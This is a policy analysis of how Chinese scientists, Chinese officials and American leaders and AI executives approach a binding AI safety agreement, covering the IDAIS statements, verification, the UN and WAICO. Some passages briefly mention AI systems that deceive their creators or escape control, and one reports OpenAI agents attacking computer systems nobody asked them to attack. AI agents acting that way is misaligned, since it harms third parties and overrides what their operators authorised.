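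There have been five dialogues, each ending in a statement. The table shows which statements five prominent Chinese participants signed. It draws on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI; the organisers' lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*; and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

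| | Oxford, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Venice, Sept 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Lists differ | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |

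FAR.AI marks Zhang as a signatory in Venice, but the organisers' list omits him. Tsinghua's notice about London names only a few of the signatories, so Xue, Zeng and Fu may have signed as well.

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the strictest. Its red lines prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Other red lines cover seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving the system's designers or regulators about any of these capabilities or actions. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. International auditors would assess each country's regulations against a global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result.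 The signatories also wanted multilateral agreements with "enforcement mechanisms".

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) proposes working in stages. The first stage is agreements on emergency preparedness, under which national safety authorities would commit to model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. In the longer term, an international regime would prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. The statement also calls for research into how states could verify one another's claims, perhaps through mechanisms built into AI chips. The Shanghai statement, which focuses on AI systems that deceive their creators, calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

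The London statement deals mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") reproduces it in Chinese and English. The statement calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

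None of the statements from Beijing, Venice and London contains the word "treaty". The London statement is the most explicit about law, because its Chinese term, 法律契约, adds "legal" to the word for "compact" that the 2025 Action Plan uses. But the parties it mentions are governments and developers, so a national law could satisfy it without any agreement between states. The Beijing statement comes closer to a binding agreement in substance, because governments could hardly run international audits and cut off market access with only political promises. These scientists have therefore asked for enforceable international limits and left governments to choose the legal form.

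Zeng had also signed two appeals in 2023, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that warns about superhuman AI. One was the open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The other was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither asked for a treaty. Other Chinese AI experts also backed the pause letter, according to SCMP's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

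Given this tradition, the Hong Kong remarks do not represent the view of Chinese scientists as a whole. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a signatory of three IDAIS statements, said almost the opposite of Gao. He said resources should go into testing the reliability and security of models rather than expanding their capabilities, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

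### Where scholars depart from the official conditions

The Beijing statement differs most clearly from the 2023 Initiative over sovereignty. The Initiative calls for full respect for differences in national policies, while the statement would have outsiders audit a country's AI regulations and deny it market access if the regulations fell short. Five prominent Chinese figures, including a former vice foreign minister, signed the statement, which would subject China's own rules to that audit.

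The scientists also soften the claim to equal development rights. The Beijing statement promises "broad access to the benefits of AI technologies" while preventing the spread of the most dangerous ones, so a country could have the benefits without a right to build every AI technology. In London the signatories wanted to delay the release of some open-weight models. The delays would fall largely on Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading ones. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua is closer to the official line. In Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, he listed widening capability gaps between countries as a governance problem.

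Xiao reduces the demand on chips to a pause in new restrictions. The Venice statement goes further and calls on states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". A government that followed this advice would not delay safety talks until export controls changed.

The UN's central role is also missing from the Beijing, Venice and London statements. The London statement gives "particular responsibility" for coordination to the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China. Sun stays closer to the official condition. He would bring the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to the UN and says he does not want a "G2" of the two powers.

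Scholars most often add to the official position by calling for ways to verify compliance. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong, another CISS researcher, asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder. The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan contain nothing comparable on compliance between states.

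Some of these omissions may mean little. Scientists writing about pathogens have no particular reason to mention chip controls, and their American co-signatories might have refused a sentence about them. The audit in the Beijing statement and the separation of safety from rivalry in the Venice statement are better evidence, because both conflict with an official condition and the signatories endorsed them anyway.

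### What fourteen rounds of Track II talks produced

Scholars and former officials from the two countries have also discussed AI in Track II dialogues, which have no government authority. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. According to Xiao and colleagues, the two sides have published project reports and three reports on AI terminology. The introduction to their 2026 collection credits the dialogue with deepening mutual understanding but does not claim that it led to any official agreement.

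The two sides need shared terms before they can write rules, though three reports on terminology may seem a small result for almost seven years of meetings. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a promise about "AI 安全" could refer to preventing accidents or to keeping out spies. The new incident channel between the two governments has a similar problem. In Hong Kong, Gong urged them to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Participants are aware of the doubts about such talks. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a CISS podcast that Xiao hosted, has a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking".

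Other unofficial talks have been more concrete. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, issued a joint statement on biosecurity and AI with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association after a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. They asked governments to cooperate more on preventing non-state actors from misusing modern bioscience. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing* describes talks about loss of control over AI that experts from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit.

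These meetings plausibly helped by giving officials on both sides access to people who already knew how their counterparts used the same words. They are a less likely source of the incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed on in September. The channel resembles the emergency contact points Xiao had proposed three weeks earlier, but a hotline is an obvious idea with Cold War precedents, and officials didn't need scholars to think of it.

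### How far these views reach policy

Several of the scholars have access to the leadership or its advisers. Gao sits on the national advisory committee. Xue advises the State Council and, with Fu and Yao, was behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned that self-improving AI could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. The IDAIS scientists presented their Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about it, by the organisers' own account.

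The scientists' access does not guarantee them influence, and judging by the official texts, Beijing seems more receptive to their milder ideas. The Venice statement of September 2024 called for mutual recognition of national safety frameworks, and ten months later the 2025 Action Plan proposed mutual recognition of safety assessments. In July 2026 Xi spoke of loss of control over AI, which these scientists had been warning about since at least 2024. Neither match proves that the scientists influenced policy, since mutual recognition is a standard idea in trade policy and Xi has many advisers. Their stronger proposals, for international audits, enforcement and verification between states, have not appeared in the official AI documents, though Beijing has had plenty of time to adopt them.

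Political limits on speech make it harder to know what Chinese scholars think. They work in universities and institutes under Communist Party supervision, and public opposition to the leadership can end a career. A scholar who repeats the official line may believe it or may only be careful. The containment argument in Global Times matched the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei, so it is poor evidence of what experts think. Departures from the official line are more informative because they carry some risk. Xiao's criticism of Beijing appeared on Tsinghua's own website, so it was evidently tolerated, but it concerned how the government had prepared for the talks, not its aims.

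Tsinghua published the London statement in full in Chinese, which is hard to explain if the most cooperative statements are meant for foreigners. However, the state news agency Xinhua's report on the Hong Kong forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"; 谢, 2026), did not mention the argument over a slowdown. It quoted speeches by university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary, and the reporter may have covered only the opening speeches.

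None of the scholars discussed here says outright that China should accept binding limits on its models while American chip controls stay in place, although the Venice statement suggests it. Their silence is hard to interpret. Perhaps few of them hold this view, but it is also the one that a Chinese scholar would have most reason to keep private.

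## What American officials and companies ask of China

The most detailed American terms for an AI agreement with China come from company executives, who have no power to sign one. President Trump, who does, rejected the thinking behind those terms in September 2026. Beijing did not always distinguish the executives' views from the government's. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

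Trump and the executives agree that the United States should not accept limits that let China pull ahead. People often call this a demand for reciprocity, but the word covers several different demands.

### Three meanings of reciprocity

- The same obligations: both countries accept the same rules. If American developers must let outsiders test a model before release, Chinese developers must too.
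- Simultaneous action: both countries start at the same time, so that neither gains while it waits for the other.
- Matching access: each country opens its markets and technology to the other as far as the other does in return.

A government can want one of these without the others. The United States and China could accept identical limits on frontier models and still refuse to sell each other chips. They could also agree on identical limits, with one country adopting them a year early.

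### Trump and Bessent on staying ahead

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Fortune, 2026). He added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He had already dismissed Amodei's proposal during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China a competitive advantage (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). On the day of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this to mean he still opposed guardrails (*'Under human control'*, 2026).

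A serious argument behind the slogans is that American rules would bind American companies at once, and courts, journalists and the companies' own staff would probably notice violations. Nobody outside China could be as confident that a Chinese laboratory was complying. If AI will largely determine which country is stronger, a rule that in practice slows only the United States could be worse than no rule.

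*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei gave two reasons. Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems, which he said American companies were working to prevent. Even if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

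Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument incomplete. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to build and use drones, and China is strong in manufacturing. He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. These are good questions that weaken the drone example in particular, but they matter less for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Bauschard himself says a large enough gap in cyber capabilities would be a serious strategic advantage.

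Trump's complaint about China's advantage would not apply to a deal that bound both countries equally, provided China kept to it. But he has also called the fear that AI will take over a "hoax", and if he believes that, he has little reason to want limits on either country. He also wants to win, so he is unlikely to accept rules that keep the two countries level. So he was not really asking China for reciprocity on safety. He and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel and hold more talks, but neither limits what American companies may build.

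Bessent's response to Chinese competition could make it harder to agree on limits. On 15 September he said the United States needed to develop more open-source models to counter China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Releasing more of these models, which cannot be withdrawn once released, would conflict with proposals, such as the one scientists made in London in April, to delay some releases until the models pass safety tests.

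Two-thirds of the senators voting must also approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said a government that wanted to control the pace of AI development would have to remove legal barriers to coordination between companies, turn the industry's consensus into law and eventually extend it abroad. He thought Trump had no interest in this and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

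### Complaints about copying

American officials and companies also want Chinese firms to stop copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to many questions. The new model can gain much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. ABC News reported that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities this way. China replied that Washington was suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

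*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in July 2026 that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals to close the gap rapidly. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) replies that distillation as Amodei describes it is a commercial concern, not a threat to national security. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. But if the lead matters for security, as Amodei believes, then distillation is also a security concern because it shortens that lead.

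The complaint also matters for judging how dangerous an American slowdown would be. If Chinese developers have caught up largely by copying, they would have less to copy once American progress slowed, and they would find it harder to take the lead than to catch up. So the more of China's progress Anthropic attributes to distillation, the less reason it has to fear that a short American slowdown would put China ahead. A lack of models to copy would not hold back Chinese firms that can already make original advances, and outsiders don't know how much of China's progress depends on copying.

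### How Amodei combines cooperation with chip controls

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing improvements in AI capabilities so that work on safety could keep up. He was not asking companies to stop training models. He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

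1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. But Stan reported that he also wanted Washington to deny China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Many Chinese readers saw these positions as contradictory.

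Amodei sees the American lead in AI as the link between chip controls and safety. Shultz quotes his rule that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before a Chinese developer that had not slowed caught up. Chip controls would lengthen the lead and so leave more time for this work. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic estimated that acting against distillation and evasion of the controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It added that a lead this large would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

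The reasoning is consistent, but American companies can use up their lead only once. If they slowed by the full nine months and China did not, the two sides would be level, and Washington would have no spare time and little leverage. Washington would do better to negotiate while it was still ahead, because an equal limit on the pace of progress would then preserve the American advantage. China would have to accept a limit that kept it in second place, even though the same limit applied to both countries.

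In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently second. They want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", implies that the United States could give up restrictions in return for Chinese limits. By contrast, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still calls for coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which leaves China with less to gain from signing.

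Seeking a very large lead carries another risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Both this warning and the prediction that a longer lead will make China more willing to talk are speculative.

The administration has not settled the matter either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, but considers a middle path more likely.

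Amodei's opposition to a pause also depends on China. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In December, however, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone could arrange such a freeze.

Amodei makes Chinese participation a condition only for a full pause or for a slowdown that would use up the American lead. His company, Anthropic, has taken smaller steps without it, inviting outside evaluators in and delaying training of its next frontier model before any Chinese company agreed to do the same.

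### Altman's deal and the employees' request

Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that Presidents Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. He also asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Staff at the leading companies had made a more modest request in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. It had 1,171 signatories at first and nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

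OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from China to their technology, and both say that protecting the American lead is a matter of national security, ABC News reported. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company at a Senate foreign relations hearing, said Anthropic had also banned companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in places such as China. He called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

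| Speaker | Main request or aim | Kind of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Keep the American lead without new limits | None on AI safety |
| Bessent | Stay ahead, with more American open-source models | None in these remarks |
| Employees of AI companies | International tools for pacing AI | Simultaneous action |
| Altman | A Trump–Xi deal and a coordinated slowdown | Simultaneous action, without matching access |
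| Amodei | A shared speed limit, with chip controls kept | The same obligations, and simultaneous action beyond the American lead, without matching access |
| Goldstein and Salib | A mutual pacing deal, reached through pressure | The same obligations |

The title of the White House fact sheet on Xi's September visit, which Amodei links to in his November essay, credits Trump with advancing a "fair and reciprocal relationship with China". "Reciprocal" probably refers mainly to trade, since Trump had used the same word for his tariffs in 2025. On AI, his officials want less access, and not only for China. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, said that brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect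 thinks the US can keep* (2026).

### What American negotiators would need to check

Americans who want a deal mainly fear that China would sign it and then break it in secret. Amodei's argument about AI building AI strengthens this fear. If models speed up their own development, a few months of hidden work could produce an advantage that keeps growing, and the side that kept the agreement might lose its lead and discover the violation too late to catch up.

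What inspectors would check depends on what the agreement limits, which even the American companies have not settled. Leicht names some candidates in his interview with Singer:

- Capabilities. An agreement could forbid models above some level of ability, for example in hacking. Inspectors would have to test models before release, including ones that companies use only internally.
- Computing power. An agreement could limit how much of it companies devote to certain work. Inspectors would need to count chips and see what the data centres were running.
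- The division of resources between running existing models and developing new ones. Inspectors would need internal records, because the same chips can do both.

Chips are physical objects, so they are probably easier to count than capabilities are to measure. But American export controls complicate the count, because a Chinese company that had bought smuggled chips would have to declare them to inspectors, and the declaration would be evidence that someone had broken American law. Some Chinese companies also train models in foreign data centres, so counting chips inside China would not be enough. A workable agreement might need an amnesty for undeclared chips, which would be difficult to combine with the crackdown on smuggling that Amodei wants.

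Amodei's evaluators are meant to make pacing commitments verifiable. They would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Leicht adds that they would need access to a company's internal models, logs and communications.

The comparison with banking works well within one country, where the supervisor and the bank answer to the same law, but less well between rivals. METR, the evaluator that Amodei names, is American, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on its reports about Anthropic. If both countries accepted the same obligations, each country's laboratories would have to admit evaluators whom the other government trusts. Anthropic, which bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models, would find it hard to admit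 evaluators trusted by Beijing. International inspectors might be easier to accept, and China has already hosted them at its chemical plants.

Scott Singer, Leicht's Carnegie colleague, thinks that China's rejection of a slowdown may not be permanent and could change if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. He calls verification essential where trust is scarce, but says that the science is "nascent" and that researchers still don't know which methods can work or which would help most. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Fortune that the two governments also had no baseline agreement on which models to test or how. Americans who make verification a condition are therefore asking for something that nobody can yet fully provide. That is a reason to fund the research, as the companies' employees asked, but it also gives opponents of a deal a respectable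 way to refuse one.

Amodei has suggested starting with something smaller. He told CBS that, at a bare minimum, the two countries should agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Taken literally, that would add little, because both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already bans developing such weapons by any means but has no inspection system. In Shultz's somewhat different account of the interview, Amodei thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. That could require more, since each government would have to make its companies stop terrorists from using their models for this purpose. Outsiders could check part of this without entering a laboratory, by testing whether released models give dangerous answers.

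## Must an agreement go through the United Nations?

China's conduct suggests that it does not strictly require an AI agreement to go through the United Nations. Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for governing AI, but in July 2026 China founded an intergovernmental AI organisation, WAICO, outside the UN system. China may therefore be open to a bilateral deal, such as Sam Altman's idea of one between Trump and Xi. If China did insist on the UN, a binding agreement would be out of reach for now, because the American government told the UN in September 2025 that it rejects global governance of AI by international bodies.

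### What "main channel" means

Chinese officials want a forum that every country can join, that decides by consensus, and that gives developing countries more say than they have in Western-led groups. At the UN, consensus does not require unanimity. The General Assembly adopts a text by consensus when no member asks for a vote, so a government that dislikes part of it can let it pass and record its objections.

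Developing countries hold a large majority of seats in the UN General Assembly. Many of them coordinate through the Group of 77, which often takes joint positions with China. According to Xinhua's *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (2025) ("UN General Assembly adopts resolution creating new mechanisms for global AI governance"), when the Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the "Group of 77 and China", called it vital that developing countries take a full part in shaping AI governance, on principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency. Beijing therefore has a practical reason to prefer the UN as well as a principled one, because it has more support there than Washington does on AI governance.

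"The UN" covers several ways of making rules, with very different legal force:

- The General Assembly can create UN bodies and recommend policies, but its resolutions on AI do not bind governments.
- A UN conference can negotiate a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it.
- The Security Council can bind every member state. It needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

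The Security Council would be the fastest way to impose a narrow AI rule on every country, such as a duty to stop terrorists from using models to build biological weapons. But fifteen governments would be legislating for the rest, which is furthest from the consensus and universal participation that Chinese officials praise about the UN. Those officials presumably have the General Assembly or a treaty conference in mind.

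### Is the UN route worth its delays?

The main argument for going through the UN is legitimacy. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and China, which had no part in it, denounced it as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992. India or Brazil could react the same way to an AI treaty drafted by the United States and China. However, the nuclear treaty restrained many other countries during the 24 years that China stayed out, so a rule can do some good before everyone accepts it.

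The practical argument for going through the United Nations is that rules which leave out some countries will have gaps. This will matter more as the technology spreads. At present, nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that covered only those two countries would reach most of the models people worry about.

One argument against going through the UN is that it is slow. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the two new AI bodies, and the General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. One of those bodies, the Global Dialogue, first met in July 2026, almost two years after the initial decision, while a frontier model can be out of date within months.

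Unwilling governments can also block an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties, works by consensus and has not produced one since 1996. Governments can sometimes get around a veto there. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A treaty on frontier models would need American and Chinese consent in any forum, which weakens the complaint about UN procedure.

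The most suspicious reading is that China favors the UN because a binding agreement is unlikely there. A government that insists on a slow forum can look cooperative while avoiding hard obligations for years. China's failure to ask for a treaty limiting AI fits this reading, but it also fits a sincere belief that a treaty is premature. Washington could find out which is true by proposing a binding text at the UN. Beijing would then have to accept, amend or refuse it in front of the developing countries it says it speaks for. The United States has done the opposite, so China has not had to choose.

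### What the UN has produced so far

In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution, adopted in March, was the Assembly's first devoted to the subject. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and calls on governments, among other things, to stop using AI that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July with American support, is about helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which is a mild complaint about export controls.

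Both resolutions passed without a vote, and neither creates legal obligations or deals with military AI. They still show that the United States and China could support each other's texts as recently as 2024, provided the texts required nothing of them.

The two new bodies have more substance. According to Xinhua, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments held in Geneva in 2026 and due in New York in 2027. It can report evidence to governments, as the UN's climate panel does, but has no power to direct them. In February 2026 the United States voted against the list of experts chosen for the panel, but the list passed by a large majority.

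At the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. The two countries were addressing different questions, how much to regulate and who gets access, and neither offered to limit its own models. Nothing the session produced could be binding in any case, because the Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion and consensus-building and gave it no power to make rules.

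### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year and a half earlier, under President Biden, the United States had led the UN's first AI resolution. Chinese officials who doubt that an American commitment will outlast the president who made it can point to this reversal.

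Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, which doesn't exclude a treaty between two governments unless it creates such a body. Trump has not ruled out every role for the UN either. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". In September 2026, he and Xi agreed on an incident channel and further talks, with no UN involvement.

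The two governments' objections leave room for a treaty in which the United States and China limit only their own developers. Washington rejects international bodies with authority over AI, and Beijing rejects exclusive groups that write rules for others. Such a treaty would not create an international authority or set rules for other countries.

### The Council of Europe's convention as a rival forum

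JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) described the European convention as the first legally binding global treaty on AI. "Global" overstates its reach, since it had only 21 signatures after two years. The 46 member states of the Council of Europe negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan but not China. China could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

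Beijing must see this as an example of what it complains about, a group of mostly rich democracies writing rules and then calling them global. The convention is also built around human rights and democracy, on which China would constantly have to defend its record. In the Europeans' defence, like-minded countries can agree on more demanding rules than 193 governments can, and no country has to join. But the Europeans also made concessions to reach agreement. The convention leaves out national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it would do little about the frontier risks that worry Washington and Beijing most.

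### WAICO's members and legal status

WAICO is a better test of the UN condition than Chinese officials' statements about it, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and campaigned for members. The 29 original signatories include twelve countries from Asia, ten from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The only European signatories were Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to the list in Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("More than 25 countries agree to create an AI cooperation organisation"). The United States, India, Japan, Britain and the EU's member states were not original signatories.

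According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed within about two weeks: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so countries that signed after the ceremony evidently qualify as founders too.

After China signed the agreement, the standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Xinhua's text of the decision contains no reservations. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first founding member to approve the agreement and that preparations for full operation were still under way. Russia's government followed on 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества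 по ИИ* (2026) ("Agreement on creating the World AI Cooperation Organization accepted"). Neither report says that the agreement had entered into force.

Russia's decree requires its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined WAICO. The UN Secretary-General keeps this record for hundreds of multilateral treaties, and WAICO's founders could have asked him to keep theirs. China's apparent role is therefore a small sign of WAICO's distance from the UN.

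### Does WAICO restrict AI?

WAICO promotes cooperation, and no official description of it mentions a limit on models. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) ("WAICO will focus on three areas of work") gives its priorities as follows:

1. Helping developing countries to build AI capabilities, through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
2. Matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects.
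3. Supporting the UN, including its Global Digital Compact and development goals, and working towards a fair system of global governance.

Xinhua adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but it is clearly meant to reassure governments that joining will restrict them little. The same report mentions but does not describe the agreement's decision procedures, which would show whether China has accepted in its own organisation the consensus rule it recommends to everyone else. If the host has extra weight in WAICO's decisions, critics will have a good case that Beijing supports equality more strongly in organisations it does not run.

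Other accounts describe a somewhat broader role for WAICO. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together among WAICO's main functions. A draft of the agreement that Kazakhstan published before the signing also mentions governance and safe development, but for civilian purposes only, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. The most ambitious description comes from a Chinese research institute, which expects WAICO to coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and to organise joint responses to cross-border AI attacks, according to a summary of its analysis in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

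Standards for classifying risk could become useful, because two governments that want to limit dangerous models first need a common way to identify them. But a research institute's hopes are weak evidence of what 38 governments have agreed to, and a standard limits developers only if someone requires them to meet it. WAICO therefore shows only that China will sign an AI treaty outside the UN when the subject is cooperation.

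### Is WAICO a rival to the UN?

Chinese officials present WAICO as a supplement to the UN. Its founding agreement requires it to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony. CGTN (2026) called it a major step by China "to practice multilateralism". Beijing argues that an organisation can stand outside the UN and still serve its aims, as many do. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also independent, but it reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council under a formal agreement. WAICO's founders have so far promised only to explore cooperation with the UN.

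Analysts cited by TNW see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7's work on AI. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". On this account, WAICO competes more with the G7 than with the UN. But its work also overlaps with the UN's, because China's own 2024 General Assembly resolution was about helping poorer countries build AI capabilities. Governments that commit money and officials' time to WAICO may have less to give the UN.

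WAICO is mostly not the sort of exclusive group that China opposes, because China invites every country to join and members can also belong to American-led groups. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after signing up to the American-led Pax Silica in Washington (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). But WAICO can still reflect the interests of China, which designed it, and few American allies are likely to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

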